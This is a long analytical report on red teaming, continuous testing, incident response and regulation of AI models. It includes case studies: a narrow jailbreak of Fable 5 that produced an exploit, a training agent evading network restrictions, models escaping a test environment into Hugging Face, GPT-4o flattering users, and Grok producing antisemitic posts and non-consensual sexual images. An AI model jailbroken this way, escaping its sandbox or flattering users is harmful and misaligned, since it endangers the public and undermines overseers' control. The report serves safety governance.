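Amazon researchers then found that they could prompt Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon reportedly told Anthropic first. According to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly also discussed the matter with US officials and raised wider concerns about the most advanced models. On the afternoon of 12 June the government, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to cut off both models for every foreign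 national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, three days after the launch.

Anthropic said that the government's letter gave no details, but it understood the concern to be that someone had found a way to jailbreak Fable 5. It objected that the bypass was narrow and amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. It said the vulnerabilities were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Anthropic argued that if governments recalled models for such findings, leading developers could hardly release anything. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) quoted her as saying that the response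 "seems way out of line" with the report's contents.

Anthropic later tested the comparison, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. This strongly supports Anthropic's view that the original report revealed no new danger. Anthropic's claim that the bypass involved only "routine defensive cybersecurity work" is less clear, because its own list of restricted uses puts writing exploits among the high-risk ones. Its first statement had not mentioned the exploit.

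The finding would probably have been graded CJS-0, since the capability gain was about zero. That grade fits Anthropic's argument, but Anthropic drafted the CJS scale after the dispute began. A government could reasonably worry that a narrow bypass, found within days, might lead to a broader one. None of the scale's four axes measures that possibility, though graders may raise a level when several findings combine.

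Anthropic repaired the safeguard anyway, working with the government to train a new classifier. The classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases and passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, a less capable model. A persistent attacker could still get an occasional answer, but Anthropic says it wouldn't be detailed enough to help. The 99 percent figure applies only to that technique, and Anthropic gave no success rate for an attacker who adapts to the new classifier.

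The repair made Fable 5 less useful. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, but didn't say by how much. Without that number, outsiders can't judge whether the repair was worth it, especially since other models could already produce the behaviour it blocks.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. *Fable's return and fallout* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the company on 26 June that the talks had made "significant progress". The government let selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after its withdrawal. Anthropic also set up a team to watch for jailbreak reports around the clock.

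Within a month, FAR.AI ran an outside test of how much it would cost to jailbreak four leading models reliably enough to get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reported that the safeguards of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each broken for under $300.

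## Assigning responsibility, release decisions and legal duties

One-off pre-release testing can end with a report and a company meeting about it, but continuous testing keeps producing findings, and each one needs somebody with the time and authority to act on it.

### One list of findings

Findings tend to reach different teams. Bounty reports go to the security team, and complaints about content go to trust and safety. The people who train the model have their own test results, the product team sees support requests, and the legal team receives letters from regulators. If three people report sexualised pictures from the image-editing assistant through three of these channels, each team may file its report as an isolated case.

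OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties on the most severe risks, names automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators and the press as possible sources of incident reports. One response plan covers reports from all these sources and sets out how staff judge severity and which teams they notify. OpenAI (2025) also described how the teams that monitor live use pass what they learn to the safety teams working earlier in development.

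Each entry on the list needs a named person as its owner, since team members can easily assume that a colleague is dealing with the problem. It also needs two deadlines, one for switching off the feature, which takes minutes, and one for repairing it, which may take weeks. The times below are illustrative and use the image editor's severity scale.

| Severity | Example | Contain within | Repair and retest within | Who can extend the deadline |
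|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Sexual image of a child | 1 hour | 10 days | Chief executive |
| 3 | Convincing fake news photograph | 1 day | 30 days | Release owner |
| 2 | Demeaning stereotypes in pictures of jobs | 2 weeks | Next model version | Head of trust and safety |
| 1 | Crude joke | No deadline | When convenient | Owner of the finding |

Many weaknesses can't be fully fixed, so "repair" has to mean getting the failure rate below an agreed level. Engineers will still miss some repair deadlines. Whoever grants an extension should write down the reason, or people will soon treat overdue repairs as normal.

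The company also has to be able to repair failures as fast as testers find them. If testers report 12 failures a week and engineers fix 10, the backlog will grow by 104 in a year. Better automated attackers will make this worse unless the company also spends more on repairs. A standing budget should cover both testing and repairs, and it should be separate from the product's launch budget, which may be gone by the time users find the first serious failure.

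Severe failures also need someone on call. A week has 168 hours, so keeping someone at work around the clock takes more than four full-time employees, before holidays and illness. Most companies will instead use a rota of people whom a monitor can wake.

According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, an OpenAI agent in training got around its network restrictions in September and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the work two and a half hours after that. The company has a central control that cuts off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, but this saves little time if people take hours to give the order.

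Drills can expose such delays before a real emergency. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance from NIST and two US security agencies, NSA and CISA, recommends drills, severity scores agreed in advance, and a channel for reports from outsiders. It also covers near misses, in which nothing went wrong but something easily could have. The guidance is about AI agents that take significant actions nobody instructed, so it excludes failures that an attacker caused, such as jailbreaks, but its routines would also suit content safety. The image editor's team could send itself a fake report on a Saturday night and time how long the feature stays on. The team could also treat a classifier outage as a near miss, even if nobody made a harmful picture during it.

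### Who can stop a release

One named person, the release owner, should approve each launch in writing and be able to reverse it. A committee can advise, but its members may each wait for someone else to object. The release owner needs a deputy for nights and holidays, and shouldn't earn a bonus for launching on time.

The person on call should be able to switch a feature off without permission, but switching it back on should require the release owner's signature. If the person on call wrongly disables photograph editing at 3 a.m., customers lose a few hours' use of it. If that person waits for permission and a report of harmful pictures was right, people may make hundreds more that nobody can recall.

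OpenAI's arrangements are among the best documented. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which the company published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal use and public release. According to 日本時事新聞, both the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. Before launch, staff try the model in their own work, and OpenAI re-examines the warnings from that period. It also brings in outside testers for its most capable models. After launch, AI agents and human investigators look for users involved in cyberattacks, biological weapons or attempts to copy the model, and for misbehaviour by the model.

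OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of senior staff, recommends which safeguards a launch needs. The group can't stop a launch itself, because OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject its recommendations. A committee of the board oversees leadership's decisions. Any employee can propose that the company make a safety incident public, and if people disagree about the proposal, the group makes the final decision.

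The executives who make the final decision must also consider revenue, but they have sometimes accepted large delays. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported that the company had paused one kind of training on its next models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. OpenAI later shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. These decisions concerned control of the models, and much less is public about who at OpenAI could withdraw a feature because of hate speech or self-harm.

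A good approval also states when it stops being valid. For the most severe risks, OpenAI records why it considers them acceptable in a model and which foreseeable conditions could undermine that judgement. Brundage and colleagues similarly recommend that the findings of outside audits lapse automatically when a key assumption no longer holds. The image editor's first approval might hold only while users can't upload photographs and the team confirms fewer than five complaints a month about sexualised pictures. Adding uploads would then require a new decision, even if the product team considered it a small change.

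### Duties at a model developer

A company that trains its own model could divide the work like this:

| Role | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Trust and safety | Writes the content policy and threat model | Grades failures, reads complaints, closes entries after a retest |
| Security | Attacks the product and runs bounties | Keeps attacking it, follows new jailbreaks, runs the on-call rota |
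| Model training | Trains the model on known failures | Repairs the model and classifiers, warns testers before each new version |
| Product | Describes the users and features, builds off switches | Announces planned changes, tells users about restrictions |
| Legal | Checks which tests are lawful and what regulators require | Reports incidents to regulators on time |
| Release owner | Approves the launch and its conditions | Stops, restricts or restores the product |

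Trust and safety closes the entries because the engineers who make a repair shouldn't decide whether it worked. Trust and safety will also tend to want a stricter classifier than product does, so the release owner should see both the failures it missed and the harmless requests it blocked before deciding how strict it should be.

### Building on someone else's model

A small company that rents a model can't retrain it and may not know how its safeguards work. A useful principle for dividing the duties, from Barrett and colleagues, is that an organisation should take on the tasks for which it has enough information and capability to act, or substantially more than others in the supply chain. The supplier knows far more about the model than the small company does, but far less about the company's users.

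Take a company of 12 people that sells a homework chatbot for teenagers. Its duties might look like this:

| Task | Small company | Model supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Content policy | A founder writes stricter rules for teenagers | Sets the minimum rules for all customers |
| Testing | One engineer runs about 300 prompts through the whole product | Searches for jailbreaks in the model |
| Specialist judgement | A child psychologist reviews doubtful answers for a few hours a month | Employs or hires experts on the most dangerous subjects |
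| Complaints | The support worker puts them on the list the same day | Accepts reports from customers and repairs the model |
| New versions | The engineer tests each one before students get it | Gives notice and keeps the old version available |
| Emergencies | Either founder can switch the chatbot off | Provides a contact who answers at night |

The supplier may not do everything in the right-hand column. Before signing, the small company should ask how much notice the supplier gives of changes, how long old versions stay available, and whether the terms allow adversarial testing. If the supplier offers fixed versions, the company should choose one and move to the next only after testing it.

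Some changes will come without notice, because a supplier can adjust a classifier while the version number stays the same. A small daily check can catch many of them. The engineer collects 100 borderline requests, of which the chatbot refuses about half, and sends them every morning. Chance alone will usually keep the number of refusals between 40 and 60. If it jumps to 72, something has probably changed, and the engineer runs the full suite. Borderline requests work better for this than plainly harmful ones, which the chatbot may still refuse after quite a large change.

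If the full test suite shows that the chatbot has become less safe, the company needs a fallback. It might return to an older version, switch to a model it has already tested from another supplier, or limit the chatbot to mathematics until the current supplier responds. Without a fallback, the company has to either keep an unsafe product running or close for the day.

The company should also send the supplier the failures it finds, with students' details removed, because other companies' chatbots probably have the same weaknesses. Developers also need to tell the companies that build on their models about known risks, as Barrett and colleagues recommend.

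### The charge of "security theater"

A company could assign all these duties and still not act on what its testers find. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) argued in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* that treating red teaming as the answer to every AI risk comes close to "security theater", measures that reassure people without making them much safer. They examined 104 research papers and six public cases, including tests of GPT-4, Bing Chat and two early versions of Claude.

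The tests often had no clear scope. Testers might be told only to find "harmful" behaviour, in the hope that different people would try different things. Testers who had little time kept returning to whatever produced harmful answers most easily, so harder subjects could go untested. Of the 104 papers, 69 dealt only with harms whose definition people dispute, such as hate speech, and 19 only with harms that nearly everyone agrees on, such as leaking private data. Feffer and colleagues think this balance is wrong. Their criticism seems too harsh for content safety, where most of the difficult decisions involve disputed harms, but they are right that testers should define and defend their idea of harm before they start.

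The companies also had no common standard for what to disclose. Only three of the six cases included public examples of harmful output, and none included the full cost. It was often impossible to tell whether a developer had fixed what its testers found. In one case from the research papers, outsiders showed that ChatGPT could be made to reveal its training data. They told OpenAI and published their findings 90 days later, and OpenAI changed the product only after publication.

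The most damaging finding is that all six tests found problems and none stopped a release. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because Feffer and colleagues looked for cases in public reports, and a company that abandons a model because of bad test results may never publish a report. A test can also be useful without stopping a launch if the developer fixes the model first. Feffer and colleagues acknowledge that companies may do more in private, and that in every case red teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed.

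OpenAI's decisions to delay training and shelve a model partly rebut the criticism, but the criticism is still strong for everyday harmful content.

Continuous testing could even make the theatre more convincing, because a company can show visitors a dashboard that updates every hour. A better check is to pick ten findings from six months ago and ask who owned each one, what that person decided, and what the retest showed. Feffer and colleagues propose questions for red teams, including who is responsible for a repair, how anyone will judge whether it works, and how the company holds people accountable. A developer that wanted to answer the charge of theatre publicly could report each quarter how many severe findings it received, how long it took to contain them, and how many were overdue.

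Testers' lack of independence is harder to fix. According to Feffer and colleagues, a company's own testers may never recommend blocking a release, while outside testers are more likely to recommend it but often have no power to enforce it.

### Independent assessors inside the companies

In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began giving outsiders much deeper access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had started receiving access similar to an employee's. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture. Anthropic thinks evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess, and hopes they will come to understand its systems about as well as its own staff do.

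Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, reported that six METR researchers have company laptops, desks in the office, and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues, and compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place in large banks. The comparison is too favorable, because METR is there at Anthropic's invitation, whereas a bank can't remove its examiners.

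Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how Anthropic's models are built. METR may tell readers about the redactions and say whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November. The first assessors, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, examine OpenAI's safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models. The rules cover how OpenAI and the assessors agree on scope, settle disputes and disclose conflicts of interest, and they include cooling-off periods. The assessors publish their own conclusions, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

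Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from two METR reports from 5 November, a broader power than the one it described in October. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The company said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR responded with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

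Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on much of the evidence, and METR found that a lot of the redacted material could support several interpretations. That is still better than trusting Anthropic's judgement alone. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but was able to say publicly that it thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

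Brundage and colleagues suggest partly solving the redaction problem by giving the public a shortened report and giving the full one to the company's board and, in some cases, a regulator. They also want standard terms, so that companies can't seek out a lenient auditor, and new ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine. They describe four levels of assurance. At the highest, auditors could rule out any important deception by the company, but the top two levels are not yet feasible.

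EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said assessors need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. Hugging Face is in early talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator. Like the government institutes, these assessors mostly specialise in subjects other than everyday harmful content, so a developer could also give a few clinicians the same kind of desk, laptop and freedom to publish.

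### What rules require once and what they require throughout

Developers already commonly promise in their safety policies to test both before and after release, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Official rules differ widely in what they require and when. The table compares the EU's AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose models, a California law, NIST's generative AI profile, the US voluntary framework of June 2026, and China's GB/T 45654-2025, a national standard for generative AI services.

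| Rule | Force | Around release | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | Binding law, voluntary code | Evaluation, adversarial testing and a model report | Incident reports, and updates when the risk changes |
| California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act | Binding | A public report on the model | Incident reports and a yearly review of the safety framework |
| NIST profile | Voluntary | Testing before deployment | Monitoring and incident disclosure |
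| US framework | Voluntary | Government access up to 30 days before release | Unclear |
| GB/T 45654-2025 | Recommended standard | A safety assessment with numerical pass marks | A new assessment after important updates |

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Following the code of practice is one way for a developer to show that it meets these duties. The strictest ones cover the most capable models, which the Act classifies as posing "systemic risk". An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the separate duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, and added a ban on "nudification" apps.

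OpenAI's governance framework shows how one company interprets the code. OpenAI will update its report on a model if it has good reason to think that its case for accepting the risk no longer holds, perhaps because of further training, a new use or a serious incident. For its most capable models, it will also decide every six months whether the report needs an update. It won't consider an update necessary if the model's abilities haven't materially changed, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the code. It may run lighter tests when it releases an updated model or suspects that the risk has changed.

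This is a duty to keep a risk assessment current, which is weaker than a duty to keep attacking the product. A company could check its report every six months and find nothing to change because nobody had looked for new jailbreaks. Still, the framework gives a strong reason to test repeatedly, because OpenAI treats a single measurement of what a model can do as a lower bound, since people may later find ways to get more out of the model. OpenAI also thinks that monitoring after release may deal with harmful manipulation, such as influence campaigns, better than testing beforehand.

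OpenAI uses the same framework for the Californian law and commits to reviewing the framework at least once a year. Both sets of duties are mainly about disasters. OpenAI's definition of systemic risk includes a model's material contribution to a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A fake nude image of one person, or one user's suicide, would fall far below that level.

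NIST's July 2024 profile covers a wider range of harms but is voluntary. Barrett and colleagues built its recommended actions into their own guidance, which follows NIST's broader framework for managing AI risk. That framework calls for organisations to decide whether deployment should go ahead and to assign responsibility for switching off a system that behaves in unintended ways. A company could cite the framework to support appointing a release owner, but no regulator would fine it for failing to appoint one.

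The US framework of June 2026 is also voluntary and is tied closely to the launch, because the government gets access beforehand. In early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information, a technology news site. Developers can't treat the framework as the limit of the government's powers, since officials forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 in the month it was announced. Anthropic says that it and the other signatories of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence have also voluntarily pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

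China's standard took effect on 1 November 2025 and is much more specific about content. It grew out of technical guidance from 2024, under which a provider builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk. Reviewers check the answers to a random sample of at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90 percent must be acceptable. The provider also needs at least 500 questions the model should refuse and at least 500 it should answer, and tests at least 300 of each. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the forbidden questions and no more than 5 percent of the permitted ones. Some of the risks are political, including content that violates "core socialist values", so a high score partly measures obedience to the state.

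Setting a limit on over-refusal is a good idea that other regulators could copy. The 90 percent pass mark is less impressive, because it allows 100 bad answers in 1,000 and they can all be about the same few subjects. If the questions are spread evenly over the 31 risks, each risk gets about 32, so a model could fail every question on three of them and still pass. The test does separate models quite well by their overall rate of acceptable answers. A model whose true rate is 92 percent will pass about 99 times in 100, and one at 88 percent about 3 times in 100.

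## Comparing the two approaches on failures that reached the public

Four well-known failures from 2025 and early 2026 suggest what each kind of testing could have prevented. They are a biased sample, because failures that testers catch before launch rarely make the news. Also, nobody can rerun a launch to check whether a different test would have caught the failure.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

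On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. ChatGPT then had about 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that its responses were geared to pleasing users even when this was bad for them. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

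OpenAI had tested the update with automated evaluations of the model's skills and behaviour, and with safety evaluations that focused mostly on malicious users. Experienced staff had also chatted with the model, and an A/B test had compared a small number of users' reactions to the new version with other users' reactions to the old one. The automated results generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the update. Some of these staff said the model felt slightly off, although nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but its release process included no test for sycophancy. It launched the update despite the staff's doubts, and later called this "the wrong call".

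The update combined several changes to training, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The A/B test was poorly suited to detecting this because, like the new reward, it measured what users liked.

OpenAI watched early use and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear something was wrong. That night the company changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The failure lasted about five days.

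A better test before the launch would probably have caught the problem. Testers could have described foolish plans to the model and checked whether it praised them, and some staff had partly noticed the problem without such a test. Rerunning the existing tests would not have helped, because OpenAI had just run them. The case also makes the two approaches harder to separate, because a pre-release evaluation of an update to a product already in use is also a retest after a change. OpenAI concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch" and promised to let problems with a model's behaviour block future launches.

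### Grok's antisemitic posts

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, runs the chatbot Grok, which has a public account on the social network X. Late on 7 July 2025, xAI updated some of the code around the chatbot and accidentally brought back old instructions that affected how it interpreted users' posts. Grok began posting antisemitic comments, some of which praised Hitler. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*.

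Users appear to have found the failure. In a statement quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025), xAI said it had acted "since being made aware of the content" and thanked "the millions of users on X". Whether and how xAI tested the update is not public.

The company blamed the code, but Musk also blamed the model. Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI Apologizes for Grok's Antisemitic Rants That Praised Hitler* quotes him as saying he had spent hours on the system prompt but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". Both explanations could be true if the old instructions brought out a tendency the model already had. In that case, a good evaluation of the model might have found the tendency, but evaluators could not have predicted that somebody would restore the instructions by accident.

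A retest straight after the code change would probably have caught this failure, because the posts were bad enough for users to notice within hours. The testers would have had to send hostile posts through all the software behind the public account, since testing the model alone would have bypassed the faulty code. If xAI had instead tested at a fixed hour each week, a test would have had only about a 10 percent chance of falling within those 16 hours.

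### Grok's sexualised images of real people

In December 2025 xAI merged its image-editing tools into X, so anyone with an account could ask Grok to alter a photograph. Requests rose sharply on 31 December after Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, up from 311,762 in the previous nine. They estimated that at least 1.8 million of the 4.4 million were sexualised images of women.

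The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, used a broader definition that included people in swimwear. It estimated that Grok made about three million sexualised images over 11 days, including 23,000 of children. It extrapolated the figure for children from 101 images in a random sample of 20,000, so sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

On 8 January, X limited image generation to paying users. About a week later, it said its public Grok account would no longer make pictures of real people in revealing clothing. Despite these restrictions, users could initially still make sexual content in private on Grok's own app and website.

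People could discover this failure without a new test. For *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin interviewed more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI. One person who worked with the image generator had often seen requests to "undress" someone since spring 2025, and estimated that Grok complied about 90 percent of the time. At that rate, a tester who made two such requests would have had a 99 percent chance of seeing the failure. In June, a post on X about Grok's responses to these requests got more than 27 million views.

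X's safety teams had repeatedly warned management that the tools could produce sexual images of children or celebrities, and they struggled to find out whom to contact at xAI. For most of 2025, xAI's own safety team had only two or three people. Some of the former employees spoke anonymously, and neither company answered the reporters' detailed questions. Musk said in January that Grok refuses to make anything illegal and that if "adversarial hacking" gets around this, xAI fixes the bug immediately. That is hard to reconcile with the fact that the tool had complied with plain requests for months.

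Nine Reuters reporters then retested Grok by giving it clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asking for sexualised or humiliating versions. According to The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent*, Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in mid-January and 29 of 43 in late January, often even after the reporters told it that the person was vulnerable or had not consented. The second rate is lower, but chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in ten. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama declined identical or nearly identical requests, which is good evidence that xAI could have prevented the failure.

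Existing laws already required X to consider such risks. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services, but Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual reports had assessed Grok, and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". In the UK, platforms must update their risk assessment before making any significant change, as the online safety regulator Ofcom (2026) noted when it began investigating X on 12 January. Ofcom was still gathering evidence in October, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026).

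The European Parliament began pushing for a ban on "nudifier" apps in mid-January, at the height of the controversy, Eunews reported. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Its wording, quoted in Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), covers realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexually explicit activities without that person's explicit consent, as well as AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Many of Grok's bikini pictures might fall outside this wording.

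The ban also applies to general-purpose tools that providers put on the market without reasonable safety measures, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026). Kitson's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (2026) gives abuse detection as an example of such a measure. Developers therefore have a strong reason to test before launch. They probably have a reason to retest too, because the ban also covers the use of a system, and a safeguard that worked at launch may later fail. Enforcement could be weak at first. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that 81 members of the European Parliament had raised concerns that Belgium, Austria and Croatia lacked a proper enforcement framework. Vergnolle questions whether the EU needed a new rule more than it needed to enforce existing ones.

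Either kind of test would have found this failure but probably not prevented it, because people at both companies already knew about it and the launch still went ahead.

### ChatGPT's safeguards in long conversations

In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges than in long ones. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions intent, but violate its safeguards after many messages over a long time. Ars Technica's *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”* connects this admission to a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide. The lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times in its conversations with him, six times as often as he did. OpenAI's *Update on mental health related work* reports that a court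 has since coordinated several similar cases in California.

OpenAI was already testing answers to questions about suicide before its launches, but a model can pass such a test and still fail hundreds of messages later. The weakness appeared as the conversation grew and did not require a faulty update. OpenAI said only that it had learned of the problem "over time", so it is unclear when it discovered the failure or how long the failure lasted. A week after the admission, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* announced parental controls and a plan to send sensitive conversations to models that reason before they answer. The work continued in May 2026, when OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) described updates for spotting risk that emerges gradually.

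A pre-release test with long simulated conversations would probably have caught the weakness. OpenAI later adopted such tests, so they were feasible, although a simulated user may behave quite differently from a teenager who returns night after night. A retest with short prompts would have missed the weakness however often OpenAI ran it.

### What each kind of test might have caught

The last two columns of the table are counterfactual judgements.

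| Failure | Tested beforehand | What changed | How people found it | How long it lasted | Would a better pre-release test have caught it? | Would a retest after the change have caught it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's sycophancy | Skills, safety and user preference, but not sycophancy | Training rewards | User feedback and OpenAI's monitoring | About five days | Probably | No, with the same tests |
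| Grok's antisemitic posts | Not public | Old instructions returned | Users saw the posts | 16 hours | Probably not | Probably, if xAI tested the whole product |
| Grok's sexualised images | Not public | Editing tools became part of X | Staff and users noticed months earlier | At least seven months, with a surge from 31 December | Yes, but xAI would probably have launched anyway | Yes, with the same problem |
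| ChatGPT's long conversations | Answers about suicide | The conversation grew longer | Unclear | Unknown | Probably, with long simulated conversations | No, with short prompts |

The antisemitic posts are the only case that clearly supports retesting over a better evaluation before release. In the two OpenAI cases, the developer lacked the right test, so running its existing tests more often would not have changed the outcome.

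### How long a failure goes unnoticed

A simple model shows when frequent testing helps. Suppose a failure appears at a random moment, and the developer tests every *T* days. Each test has an independent probability *d* of catching the failure. The first test comes *T*/2 days later on average. It takes 1/*d* tests on average to catch the failure, so the developer waits through another 1/*d* − 1 intervals. The mean time to detection is

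*T*/2 + *T*(1/*d* − 1) = *T*(1/*d* − 1/2).

On these assumptions, a yearly test that catches 90 percent of failures takes 365 × (1/0.9 − 1/2), or about 223 days, to find a failure on average. A weekly test that catches only 30 percent takes 7 × (1/0.3 − 1/2), or about 20 days, which is about 11 times as fast.

The advantage depends on each weekly run having a fresh chance of success. A regression suite doesn't work like that if it contains the same prompts every time. Suppose it always catches 30 percent of failures and always misses the other 70 percent. Any single run still catches 30 percent, but the long-run results are completely different:

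| Weekly test | Failures caught after 1 test | After 10 tests | After 52 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each run has an independent 30 percent chance | 30% | 97% | Nearly 100% |
| A fixed suite always misses the same 70 percent | 30% | 30% | 30% |

For the failures that the fixed suite misses, *d* is zero and the mean delay is infinite. The yearly test overtakes this suite after about four months, because by then there is a one-in-three chance that it has taken place, and it catches 90 percent of failures when it does. Real suites fall between the two rows, because a model's answers vary and a prompt that passes today may fail next week.

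Without new tests, the failures in the second row would never turn up. If testers write new prompts every 30 days, and each new set has a 10 percent chance of exposing a failure that the suite misses, the mean delay is 285 days.

Users may notice obvious failures in a popular product before even well-scheduled tests detect them. OpenAI recognised the sycophancy problem within about three days. A daily test with a 30 percent chance of detecting it would have taken 2.8 days on average. Scheduled tests are more valuable for failures that users won't report, perhaps because they are in distress or because they got what they wanted.

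A test that runs before a change goes live avoids the delay if it catches the failure. This matters most when harm accumulates quickly. At the height of the Grok scandal, the chatbot was making about 200,000 sexualised images of women a day. At that rate, a 20-day delay would mean four million images, and even a weekly test would have been far too slow.

The model also leaves out the time between finding a failure and acting on it. OpenAI changed its system prompt within hours of deciding the behaviour was unacceptable. At xAI, more than six months passed between the widely viewed post about undressing requests and the first restrictions on image generation, and reducing *T* to zero would have done little to shorten that delay.

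### "Release first, fix later"

A company that expects to find failures after launch has an excuse to look less carefully beforehand. Users then do the testing without agreeing to it, and people who never use the product may be harmed. xAI's thanks to "the millions of users on X" in July 2025 make this objection seem fair, since anyone who saw the antisemitic posts had become an unpaid tester.

One reply is that a launch reveals things no laboratory test can, so a company that waited until it had anticipated every use would never release anything. OpenAI admits that its evaluations won't catch everything and that real use helps it spot subtle problems, such as changes in tone. It had underestimated how many people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

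But this only justifies releasing despite unknown risks, so it doesn't excuse xAI, which launched its image tools with a known failure. To avoid using later tests as an excuse, a developer can set its release threshold without counting them. It can also release in stages to people who opt in, as OpenAI proposed with an "alpha" phase after the GPT-4o failure. However, the A/B test in that case is a warning that a staged release helps only if the developer measures harm as well as satisfaction.

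How much a developer can reasonably leave until after launch also depends on whether the damage can be reversed. If a chatbot flatters someone about a bad poem, an apology and an update may be enough, but they can't undo a suicide or remove a fake picture from thousands of phones. For harms like these, the objection is right, and continuous testing is useful mainly for catching safeguards that later stop working.

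### Money and mistaken refusals

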